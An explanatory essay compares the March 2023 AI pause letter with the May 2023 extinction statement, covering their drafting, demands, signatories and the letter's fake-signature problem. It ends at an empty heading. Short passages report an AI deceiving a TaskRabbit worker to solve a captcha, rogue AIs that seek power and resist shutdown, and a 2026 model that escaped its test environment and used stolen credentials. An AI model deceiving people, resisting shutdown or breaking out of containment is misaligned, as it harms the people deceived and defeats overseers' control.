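# The March 2023 AI pause letter and the May 2023 extinction statement compared

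## What were the two documents, and who was behind them?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of about 600 words. Its signatories named several dangers of artificial intelligence, including propaganda and loss of control of civilisation, and asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words warning about human extinction. Its signatories asked for no specific policy.

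### Spring 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a large language model. Such programs learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. In the announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted in a blog post dated the same day, OpenAI said GPT-4 showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but fell short of people in many real situations. OpenAI also published a system card, a document on the model's risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) retold one episode from the card in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that a prompt could lead GPT-4 to trick a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

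FLI dated its letter 22 March but probably published it on 29 March. SiliconANGLE's *Tech executives, researchers and others call for pause on cutting-edge AI* (2023), a news report of 29 March, gives that day as the release date, as does Mathews (2023) in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*. Some accounts give 28 March instead, probably because people read a leaked copy that day. FLI admitted in its FAQs that the text had spread on social media while still under embargo.

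On 12 April, FLI followed its letter with a paper of policy recommendations. On 1 May, news outlets reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technology underneath systems like GPT-4. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023), he wanted researchers to slow AI development until they understood the risks better. FLI had asked for something similar, though Hinton had not signed its letter. He left so he could speak more freely, and the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that warnings from insiders like him were getting particular attention.

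Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to discuss regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI then told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention. A week before the statement appeared, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement on 30 May, after two months of argument about the letter.

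### The two organisations

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in March 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre. The institute works on large-scale dangers from technology, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and focuses on AI.

FLI used open letters from the start. At its first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, it circulated a four-paragraph letter on research priorities for AI, along with a twelve-page research agenda. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed the letter. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in all areas) and people who thought the press dwelt too much on the dangers. The letter therefore praised AI's possible benefits and called for research on its pitfalls,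 but did not call for anyone to stop anything. In that last respect it looks more like CAIS's statement than FLI's 2023 letter.

Musk gave FLI $10 million that year, and it used $7 million in a first round of grants to 37 research projects. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, California, that led to a set of principles for AI development, which FLI cited in the opening lines of the pause letter. After that it campaigned more, pushing for laws against autonomous weapons and for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. By March 2023 it was, according to Fortune (2023), among the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation of AI. News reports on the letter also mentioned Musk's funding. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, introduced FLI as a nonprofit that Musk funded and advised, and Reuters' *AI experts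 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called his foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected that to a major donor.

CAIS was much younger than FLI. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded it in San Francisco in 2022. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the group's mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI" through research, advocacy and field-building (drawing more people into the subject and training them). Its early projects served researchers more than the public: an online course in machine learning safety, a computing cluster for safety research, and a fellowship for philosophers. FLI's notes to the pause letter cite a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika on analysing existential risk in AI research.

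FLI's staff composed the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. The remaining signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. The idea for the statement came from someone outside CAIS, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. The author's note to Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) credits him with initiating it. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field human extinction had been a taboo topic, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. CAIS gave a similar reason in the preamble to the statement, saying it wanted to create "common knowledge", a term from game theory, of how many experts were worried. A public list of names lets people who hold a view privately know that the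 others hold it too.

### Extinction, loss of control and present harms

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but a small group, or the machines themselves, hold power forever. The press often uses the two terms interchangeably. Roose's report on the statement, for example, begins with an "existential threat", although CAIS had written only "extinction".

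Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. It could lead to disaster without ending in extinction. Krueger's testimony includes a standard version of the argument. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Even experts cannot explain how the resulting systems work, and developers know how to give them the intended goals only approximately. If a system is far more capable than people, a small error in its goals might lead it to take resources that people need to survive and use them for its own purposes. Krueger also described a slower path that involves no rebellion by AI, in which companies replace workers with AI and governments hand decisions to systems that act too fast for people to participate meaningfully.

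Researchers disagreed then, and still disagree, about how likely any of this is. Roose noted in 2023 that researchers who expected large disruptions sometimes didn't explain how they would happen, and that sceptics thought the technology too immature to threaten anyone's existence. Extinction might also happen with humans in control of the AI, if somebody used it to design a weapon. CAIS's sentence doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, so it covers all these routes.

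Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do. FLI's FAQs list discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* put more weight on exploited workers and stolen data. Present and future harms are not always easy to separate. The same passage of FLI's letter mentions machine-made propaganda, which already existed in 2023, and the automation of all jobs, which had not happened.

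### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, shaped how both texts were received. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control as they become more capable, and many came to the field because they worried about extinction or other catastrophe. AI ethics researchers study how AI affects people now, including who is harmed by biased decisions, whose labour and data go into models, which companies gain power and who can hold them to account. The two groups disagree largely about priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the statement, puts the ethics side's question well. It accepts that extinction would be bad but asks why it should come first, when a global priority ought to be urgent as well as important and other dangers have already arrived.

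The labels make the camps look more separate than they are. The first note to FLI's letter lists works from both literatures. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger of machines that outthink people, stands there beside a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the social and environmental costs of large language models. The same note includes a 2022 paper on how current and near-term AI could itself add to existential risk, from a conference on AI and ethics. (Shared citations did not buy agreement: Reuters reported that four experts whose work FLI had cited were unhappy with the letter.)

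The two organisations also overlapped on policy. In its newsletter the week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with AI's social consequences. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, whether copyright violation or help with a chemical weapon. Another would guarantee that a human can override a system's decision. FLI had also called for liability in its letter, and wrote in its FAQs that present harms and larger risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". The overlap means that nobody had to choose between the two concerns, and many researchers work on both. It does not settle whether the two organisations' publicity pulled attention away from present harms.

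### Why the comparison is difficult

It would be convenient if the texts differed only in the dangers they name. They differ in nearly everything else too.

| | The letter | The statement |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Organiser | FLI | CAIS |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Dangers | Propaganda, loss of jobs, replacement of humans, loss of control | Extinction |
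| Demand | A pause of at least six months, plus new rules and oversight | None beyond making the risk "a global priority" |
| Signatures | Open web form; false names got through at first | Private approaches to experts first; CAIS confirmed names by email or personal contact |

On the day the statement was released, Roose noted that the chief executives of three leading AI companies had signed it, while the letter had few signatures from those companies. Several explanations are possible, and two documents are too few to tell them apart. Extinction alone was perhaps easier to agree on than a list of dangers. The letter would also have required these executives to halt their own work, while the statement required nothing of them. Timing may have mattered too. By the end of May, Hinton had left Google and Altman had testified, so an executive who signed was no longer speaking out alone.

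Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or about the remedies. But when he said he worried about diluting the message, he was referring to a long menu of interventions, not a long list of dangers. In a later newsletter, CAIS drew a similar contrast, describing its own text as an attempt to establish a consensus about risks and FLI's as a call for a pause in training.

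### What became of the pause

No laboratory adopted the pause, and no government imposed the moratorium that FLI had proposed as a fallback. FLI believed that the companies would like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and it had hoped that a joint public commitment would remove that pressure. Altman did say in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that was the company's own schedule, and he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. A year after the letter's publication, Aguirre wrote that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for training still larger systems.

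OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and models far stronger than GPT-4 are now ordinary products. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a breach by its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which had broken out of a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and entered another organisation's systems with stolen credentials. By then Krueger, whose 2023 sentence contained no demand, was calling for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. After the breach, employees of the leading laboratories published their own open letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to, rather than a pause.

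## What does each text claim, and what does it ask for?

### The letter's four questions

In a line under its letter's title, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It then gave its reasons. The letter cited one of the Asilomar principles, which holds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care. FLI argued that nobody was planning at that level, and that the labs were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build machines that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

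The March letter then asks whether people should let machines fill public channels with propaganda and falsehood, automate every job (including the fulfilling ones), build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation.

The pause letter's questions move roughly from near-term concerns to remote ones. A reader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still object to propaganda, which may have helped FLI collect signatures from people who agreed on little else.

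The third question comes closest to extinction. "Replace us" could mean killing everyone, or taking over the work and the decisions while people live on. The fourth is vaguer, since a civilisation could lose control to rebellious machines or through the gradual handover that Krueger later described to Canadian parliamentarians. FLI did not choose between these readings. The letter's body, roughly 590 words long, contains neither "extinction" nor "existential". The latter appears only in the titles of works in the notes and the names of signatories' institutes.

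All four questions in FLI's letter begin with "Should we", so they are about choices rather than forecasts. FLI then wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection is about who decides, and it would apply even if every system turned out to be safe. CAIS's sentence contains no similar objection.

In the pause letter, FLI did not mention present harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy or the exploited labour behind AI systems. It listed eight qualities that it wanted researchers to improve in existing models, from accuracy to loyalty, but did not include fairness. FLI also wanted developers to be liable for "AI-caused harm", which could include biased decisions, though it did not say so.

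### The pause and its fallback

The March letter asked for less than the word "pause" suggests. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4 and its rivals, and most AI research could have continued. The letter described the request as "merely a stepping back" from the race to ever larger models, and the Future of Life Institute added in its FAQs that it concerned only a very small group of developers. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors.

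The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as critics noticed at once. Developers can't fully measure what a model can do until they have trained it, so a rule about training needs some other criterion. In the FAQs, FLI suggested pausing training runs above some threshold of total computation, but gave no number. It also restated its demand there as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a slightly different rule because a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

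FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It made this request in one sentence and did not specify which governments should act, what legal powers they should use, or how long the moratorium should last.

During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard borrowed from criminal law. FLI claimed in a note that there was ample legal precedent for this, and cited principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's standard is weaker, since most people would accept that a modern car poses no unreasonable risk, but few would call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

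The pause was to last at least six months. FLI also wrote in the letter that developers should build powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems with greater potential effects. Taken literally, this rule has no end date and puts the burden of proof on the developer. FLI conceded in the FAQs that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them.

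FLI quoted OpenAI to support its timing. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." However, FLI wanted a halt, which went further than the slower rate of growth OpenAI had written about.

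FLI also argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before. The letter's examples were human cloning, eugenics, changes to the human germline (the genes people pass on to their children) and gain-of-function research (making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them). These are poor precedents for a six-month pause in which experts would write safety protocols. Eugenics, for example, was not paused for that purpose. The FAQs contain a better precedent. Scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar then prohibited certain experiments and set rules for the rest.

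### The governance measures

In parallel with the pause, FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on at least seven things:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to help people tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
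- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

These measures address the first two questions better than the pause does. A halt on larger models would have done nothing about propaganda from GPT-4, which was already on the market, or about jobs that existing systems could do. Watermarks might have helped with the propaganda. The pause bears mainly on the third and fourth questions, about minds that don't exist yet. FLI therefore combined an emergency measure against the more speculative dangers with fairly ordinary regulation for the others, and signatories had to endorse both.

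The Future of Life Institute's April policy paper, *Policymaking In The Pause*, also has seven recommendations, but they differ slightly from the letter's. Model leaks became a separate item, and the institutions for coping with disruption dropped out of the headings. None of the headings covers the pause or jobs, which the letter's second question was about. In an institute press release later in 2023, Anthony Aguirre insisted that the letter "wasn't just a warning" and had proposed policies for safe development. The letter's list does propose such policies, but by then most people had been discussing the letter for months as a call to stop.

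### The letter's notes

FLI cited twelve works for one claim, that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and ...". Eight are about alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) or machines that surpass people. These include books by Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Stuart Russell, who advised on the letter. Another of the twelve is a paper on how language models might affect the labour market.

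The works on present harms are in the minority. One is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, whose criticisms include the biases of large language models, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Another is "Ethical and social risks of harm from language models", by Weidinger and colleagues. The 2022 paper on current AI and existential risk, which Shiri Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, belongs partly with these two. Such systems could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, for example, according to Reuters.

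None of the four questions has a citation of its own. The nearest note supports the preceding claim, that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model. Readers who want evidence that machines might replace humanity have to guess which of the twelve works to open. "Stochastic Parrots", one of the twelve, makes an argument about bias that FLI left out of the letter.

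Some of the cited researchers objected to this use of their work. Tegmark told Reuters that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. He was right about that sentence, because Bender and her colleagues do describe risks to society. But almost any work on the dangers of AI would support such a general sentence, so the citations provide little evidence for the specific claims that follow.

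FLI based its claim that the top labs acknowledged these risks on two news stories, one about an interview in which Sam Altman admitted to being a little scared and one in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind urged caution. Hendrycks, the CAIS director whose paper was among the twelve works, defended FLI's letter two months before CAIS published its own statement. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan events", which look unlikely but would be devastating.

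### The statement, phrase by phrase

The Center for AI Safety's statement is a single sentence, with no notes or list: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The extinction statement calls for "mitigating" the risk of extinction from AI, which means making it smaller or less severe. Signing does not commit anyone to removing the risk or to any method. Someone who wants to stop AI development can sign, and so can a chief executive who believes that careful companies should build the technology before careless ones do. The statement also doesn't specify whether governments, companies or researchers should do the work.

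The extinction statement refers to "the risk of extinction from AI", which assumes that a risk exists but doesn't specify how large it is, when extinction might happen, or how AI might cause it. One signatory might put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and another at one in two.

CAIS did have a more detailed view of how things might go wrong. Weeks after the statement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the main sources of danger into four categories, which the Center for AI Safety later summarised on its website:

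- **Malicious use:** people deliberately do harm with AI, for instance by engineering a pandemic.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and states to rush development and hand over control.
- **Organisational risks:** labs cause accidents, leak their models or lose them to thieves.
- **Rogue AIs:** systems pursue flawed goals, seek power and resist being shut down.

CAIS's longer summary includes all four of FLI's dangers: propaganda (under malicious use), mass unemployment (under the AI race), replacement by machines, and loss of control. It presents them as routes to catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. The two organisations differed more in how many of their concerns they put to signatories than in what worried them.

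CAIS asked for "a" global priority, not the highest one, so a government could agree and still spend more on pandemics. "Global" suggests that countries should act together, but the statement names no treaty, institution or sum of money that anyone could use to check whether they had.

The closing comparison to pandemics and nuclear war gives readers a sense of scale, since states already spend heavily and negotiate with rivals over disease and nuclear weapons. It also makes the statement ambiguous, because a pandemic or a nuclear war can kill millions without ending the species, so "societal-scale" is a wider category than extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who signed the statement, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously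 without panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

### The preamble and the press release

CAIS published its short statement with longer texts, including a 78-word preamble on the web page. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, CAIS acknowledged that many people, from researchers to politicians, were already discussing a wide range of "important and urgent risks", but said that some of the gravest were still hard to speak about openly. CAIS wanted to open up discussion of these graver risks, which is the clearest reason it gave for singling out extinction.

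The Center for AI Safety headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a more alarming claim than the one the signatories had endorsed. The headline seems to compare the risks themselves, whereas the signed statement compares their priority. It also leaves out pandemics, the milder of the statement's two comparisons.

The release is more balanced further down. CAIS called it crucial to address harms that people around the world were already experiencing. Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and said that industry and governments "need to also seriously confront" a possible threat to human existence. He compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists could still discuss what was coming, and noted that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. He also went a little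 further than the statement by asking for guardrails, new institutions and global action, with as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

A week later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed misinformation, arbitrary bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as further risks in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Around the same time, it promised its own policy recommendations in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. CAIS therefore named bias, which FLI had left out of its letter, but did so in a newsletter that nobody had signed. The signed statement was only 22 words long, so it was easy to print in full without these qualifications.

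| | The letter | The statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Propaganda and untruth; automation of all jobs; nonhuman minds that replace people; loss of control of civilisation | Extinction from AI |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4; shared safety protocols; seven governance measures | A global priority, with no specific action |
| Addressee | AI labs first; governments if the labs fail to act; developers and policymakers for the governance measures | Nobody in particular |
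| Length | About 590 words, plus five notes | 22 words, plus a preamble of 78 |
| Evidence cited | Twelve works on risk, two news stories, two papers on GPT-4, the OECD principles | None |

The extinction statement gives no evidence or argument, so it relies on its signatories to persuade. A reader who doubts that AI could cause extinction learns only that Hinton, Bengio and others take the possibility seriously. The FLI letter also had famous signatories, but it gave reasons that readers could dispute.

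### Why the drafters wrote them this way

Hendrycks wanted a short text that experts could sign despite their disagreements. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because "it dilutes the message". He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that the core message of a longer statement can get lost and that "people might object to small details". When one of Meyer's colleagues at Fortune asked why CAIS had proposed no policies, Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about which ones could reduce the risks.

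The only additions that Hendrycks said would dilute the statement were policy proposals. The worry about losing the core message could also apply to naming more dangers, as could the wish to unite people who disagreed about specific risks. But he did not claim that a second or third danger would have weakened the statement, so quoting him as evidence that a warning should name a single danger stretches what he said.

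In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in August, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023) proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI labs, human oversight of critical decisions, and more funding for safety and for research on social impacts. Both had volunteered to help construct the extinction statement and collect signatures. They attributed present harms and extinction risk partly to the same two problems. Developers do not know how to make systems behave exactly as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing systems without enough checks. To illustrate the first problem, they cited an American health system whose algorithm used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. FLI had already asked for audits, tracking of computing power and money for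 safety research, so the people who drafted the two texts wanted many of the same things.

FLI does not seem to have explained publicly why it chose its four dangers. The closest it came was in its FAQs, where it said that it did care about present harms and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, US Federal Trade Commission action against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. It also wanted "all concerned stakeholders" to be able to contribute, which sounds like a reason for a broad letter. But FLI published the FAQs on 31 March, after critics had accused it of ignoring present harms, so they are better evidence of how it defended the letter than of how it drafted it.

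A year later, FLI still described several dangers, but the list had changed. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) kept misinformation and automation, and added biological and chemical weapons and the concentration of power in a few hands. He dropped the nonhuman minds of the third question, although he still wrote of systems that nobody could control. He, at least, treated the letter's four questions as examples that could change with the debate.

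Tegmark talked more about the demand than the dangers. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Hendrycks wanted something similar for extinction risk, and described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

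Tegmark also said, six months after the letter and with no pause having happened, that he had never expected an immediate one. But in its March FAQs, FLI had said its "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and use the time to coordinate on safety.

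## Who signed each document, and what did their signatures mean?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio signed both documents, Hinton signed only the statement, and LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, signed neither.

| | Signed the statement | Did not sign the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the letter | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
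| Did not sign the letter | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng |

People who explained their choices mostly talked about the pause or their own position, and hardly ever about the number of dangers each document named. These explanations give little support to the idea that the heads of the AI companies preferred the statement because it named only one danger.

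### People who signed both

Bengio and Russell, who both signed the letter, had advised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on drafting it. Their worries differed somewhat. According to DW, Bengio feared that AI systems might adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a goal that people had set, and that something like evolution might make the systems more selfish. In FLI's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), issued six months after the letter, he also wrote of threats to democracies. In the same release, Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that success in AI would mean the end of human control over the future.

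Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards), also signed both. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's early signatories, reports that he worried about systems that optimise the goal people specify instead of the one they want, which is a classic argument for extinction risk. He also worried about propaganda and about chatbots that, unlike respectable journalists, never retract their errors, and he complained that AI developers ignored ordinary engineering caution. Someone with these concerns could sign the March letter about several dangers and the May statement about extinction without changing his mind.

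In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the letter's signatories welcomed the statement as "a valuable supplement". The signatory thought a very simple claim made it easier to win support from a broad coalition and keep the discussion on topic.

### Names on only one list

Meyer noticed that Musk and Apple co-founder Wozniak were missing from the statement. People who are missing may have refused to sign, or may never have been asked. FLI put a web form under its letter, so anyone who had heard of it could sign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed its sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. Roose reports that it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed.

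Wozniak's later comments are consistent with a refusal to sign the extinction statement. In FLI's September press release, he warned about "horrible people" using AI to do evil things and asked for rules that hold human beings responsible. Someone whose main worry is crime might find a sentence about extinction irrelevant. The same guess doesn't fit Musk well, since he had often warned that runaway AI might threaten humanity, as Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the letter came out.

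The positions of the AI company heads are easier to interpret, because the letter was addressed to them and they did not sign it. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer pointed out that the 22-word extinction statement hardly has more nuance, but it does drop the call for a pause. Anthropic, Amodei's company, was non-committal in March. A spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety, and referred him to an older blog post. According to a participant in *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis had once said in an interview that DeepMind "potentially" had a responsibility to pause at some point. He may have supported the idea of a pause but thought it was too early for one.

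Competition law may have made company leaders more careful. A commenter in *Request to AGI organizations*, another LessWrong discussion, suggested that AI companies were staying silent about a pause because a joint slowdown might break antitrust rules. The commenter mentioned that regulators had raided the offices of fashion companies that talked about slowing down their fashion cycles. This is only a guess about the labs' motives, and critics of the statement later made less charitable ones. Still, a chief executive takes on much less legal risk by calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority than by agreeing with rivals to stop work.

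Hinton had a simpler reason for not signing the letter. Meyer wrote that Hinton had been holding back from criticising any company while Google employed him. He left Google in May, after the letter and before the statement. If the statement had come out first, he might have not signed that instead, regardless of the dangers it named.

Lower-ranking employees had more freedom. O'Callahan, a Google engineer, signed the pause letter and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not his employer. According to Roose, FLI got few such signatures from the leading labs. CAIS got signatures for the extinction statement from executives at Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed.

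CAIS also listed scientists respected in the field: Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell; David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo; and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT. It listed AI professors from Chinese universities too. Other signatories had no connection with AI research, such as Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

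Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben, one of the outsiders, why he had signed when attention to AI might come at the expense of the climate. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped that people might "actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". He didn't mention how AI might kill anyone. His argument for acting early would have applied equally well to a statement listing more dangers.

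### People who refused to sign the letter

Some people refused to sign the letter because they thought a pause would do harm. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter. According to Kahn, Ng argued that AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, that only governments could enforce a pause, and that governments would set a terrible precedent by halting technologies they did not understand. These were objections to the pause itself, so removing propaganda or jobs from the letter's list would not have answered them.

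Others refused to sign because FLI had asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to argue that AI might kill everyone, wrote in Time magazine that he would not sign because six months was far too short. He still called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing. His colleague Nate Soares held much the same view but signed. Since they agreed about the danger and the weakness of the demand, they must have disagreed about what a signature means, and for Soares it was enough that the letter pointed in the right direction.

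Several participants in the LessWrong discussion took a stricter view of signing. One disagreed with the letter's recommendation and thought that reason enough not to sign. This person doubted that any audit or protocol could prove future systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They imagined that if the letter worked, the companies would pause, write some protocols and declare them sufficient. A signatory who then objected would have to explain why they had signed a letter saying that such protocols were possible, and might lose listeners' trust.

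Someone replied that FLI had asked for at least six months, so a person who expected the protocols to take much longer could sign in good conscience. The objector conceded that they had misread the letter, but then worried that governments would intervene clumsily or corruptly, and decided to think about it overnight. Each added proposal gives someone who reads the letter strictly another possible reason not to sign.

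Another participant declined to sign because they thought a ban on training larger models would push researchers to look for better methods instead, which they saw as the more dangerous route to very capable AI. They accepted that the letter might have good side effects, such as practice for later pauses, but did not think these outweighed the harm. They said they weren't judging anyone who did sign.

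One reader in the discussion also complained that the letter's four questions were "very different concerns" that watered down the problem, and that most were about how companies use AI systems rather than how they develop them. But the same reader liked FLI's policy proposals. Most other objections in the thread are to the pause, the protocols or the way FLI collected names.

### The web form and the false names

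Struckman and Kupiec write that FLI personally approached top researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, and that hundreds signed. FLI then opened the form to everyone with too few checks, and pranksters found it before the press embargo ended.

Some of the false signatures used famous names. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list, which made it look as if Altman were asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it heard. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Participants in the LessWrong discussion also found an entry for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's [sic] Republic of China".

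LeCun's name did more damage because he was a plausible signatory. He said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. A forum participant said the entry was deleted too late, because LeCun had already heard about it. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that some of the names shocked them and that the list was "basically impossible to vet".

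Another participant in the discussion had once run a petition with a friend, and the two of them had read each name before adding it. This person estimated that checking email addresses would delay the prominent signatories by six to 48 hours and keep the list trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) soon stopped displaying new names while it caught up on its checks, and said that it had directly verified those near the top. For its more recent open letters, it checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review the data. It marks a signature as verified only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration.

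CAIS avoided most of these problems by confirming every signature through email or personal contact. A small team could do this because CAIS sought signatures from a few hundred well-known people, not the general public. More than 350 had signed by the day of publication.

The false names were embarrassing, but they cast little doubt on the comparison between the lists. Nobody disputes that Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak signed the letter, and several of the best-known signatories later wrote statements for FLI's press release. The thousands of less familiar names are less certain, and so is the total.

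### How many people signed the letter?

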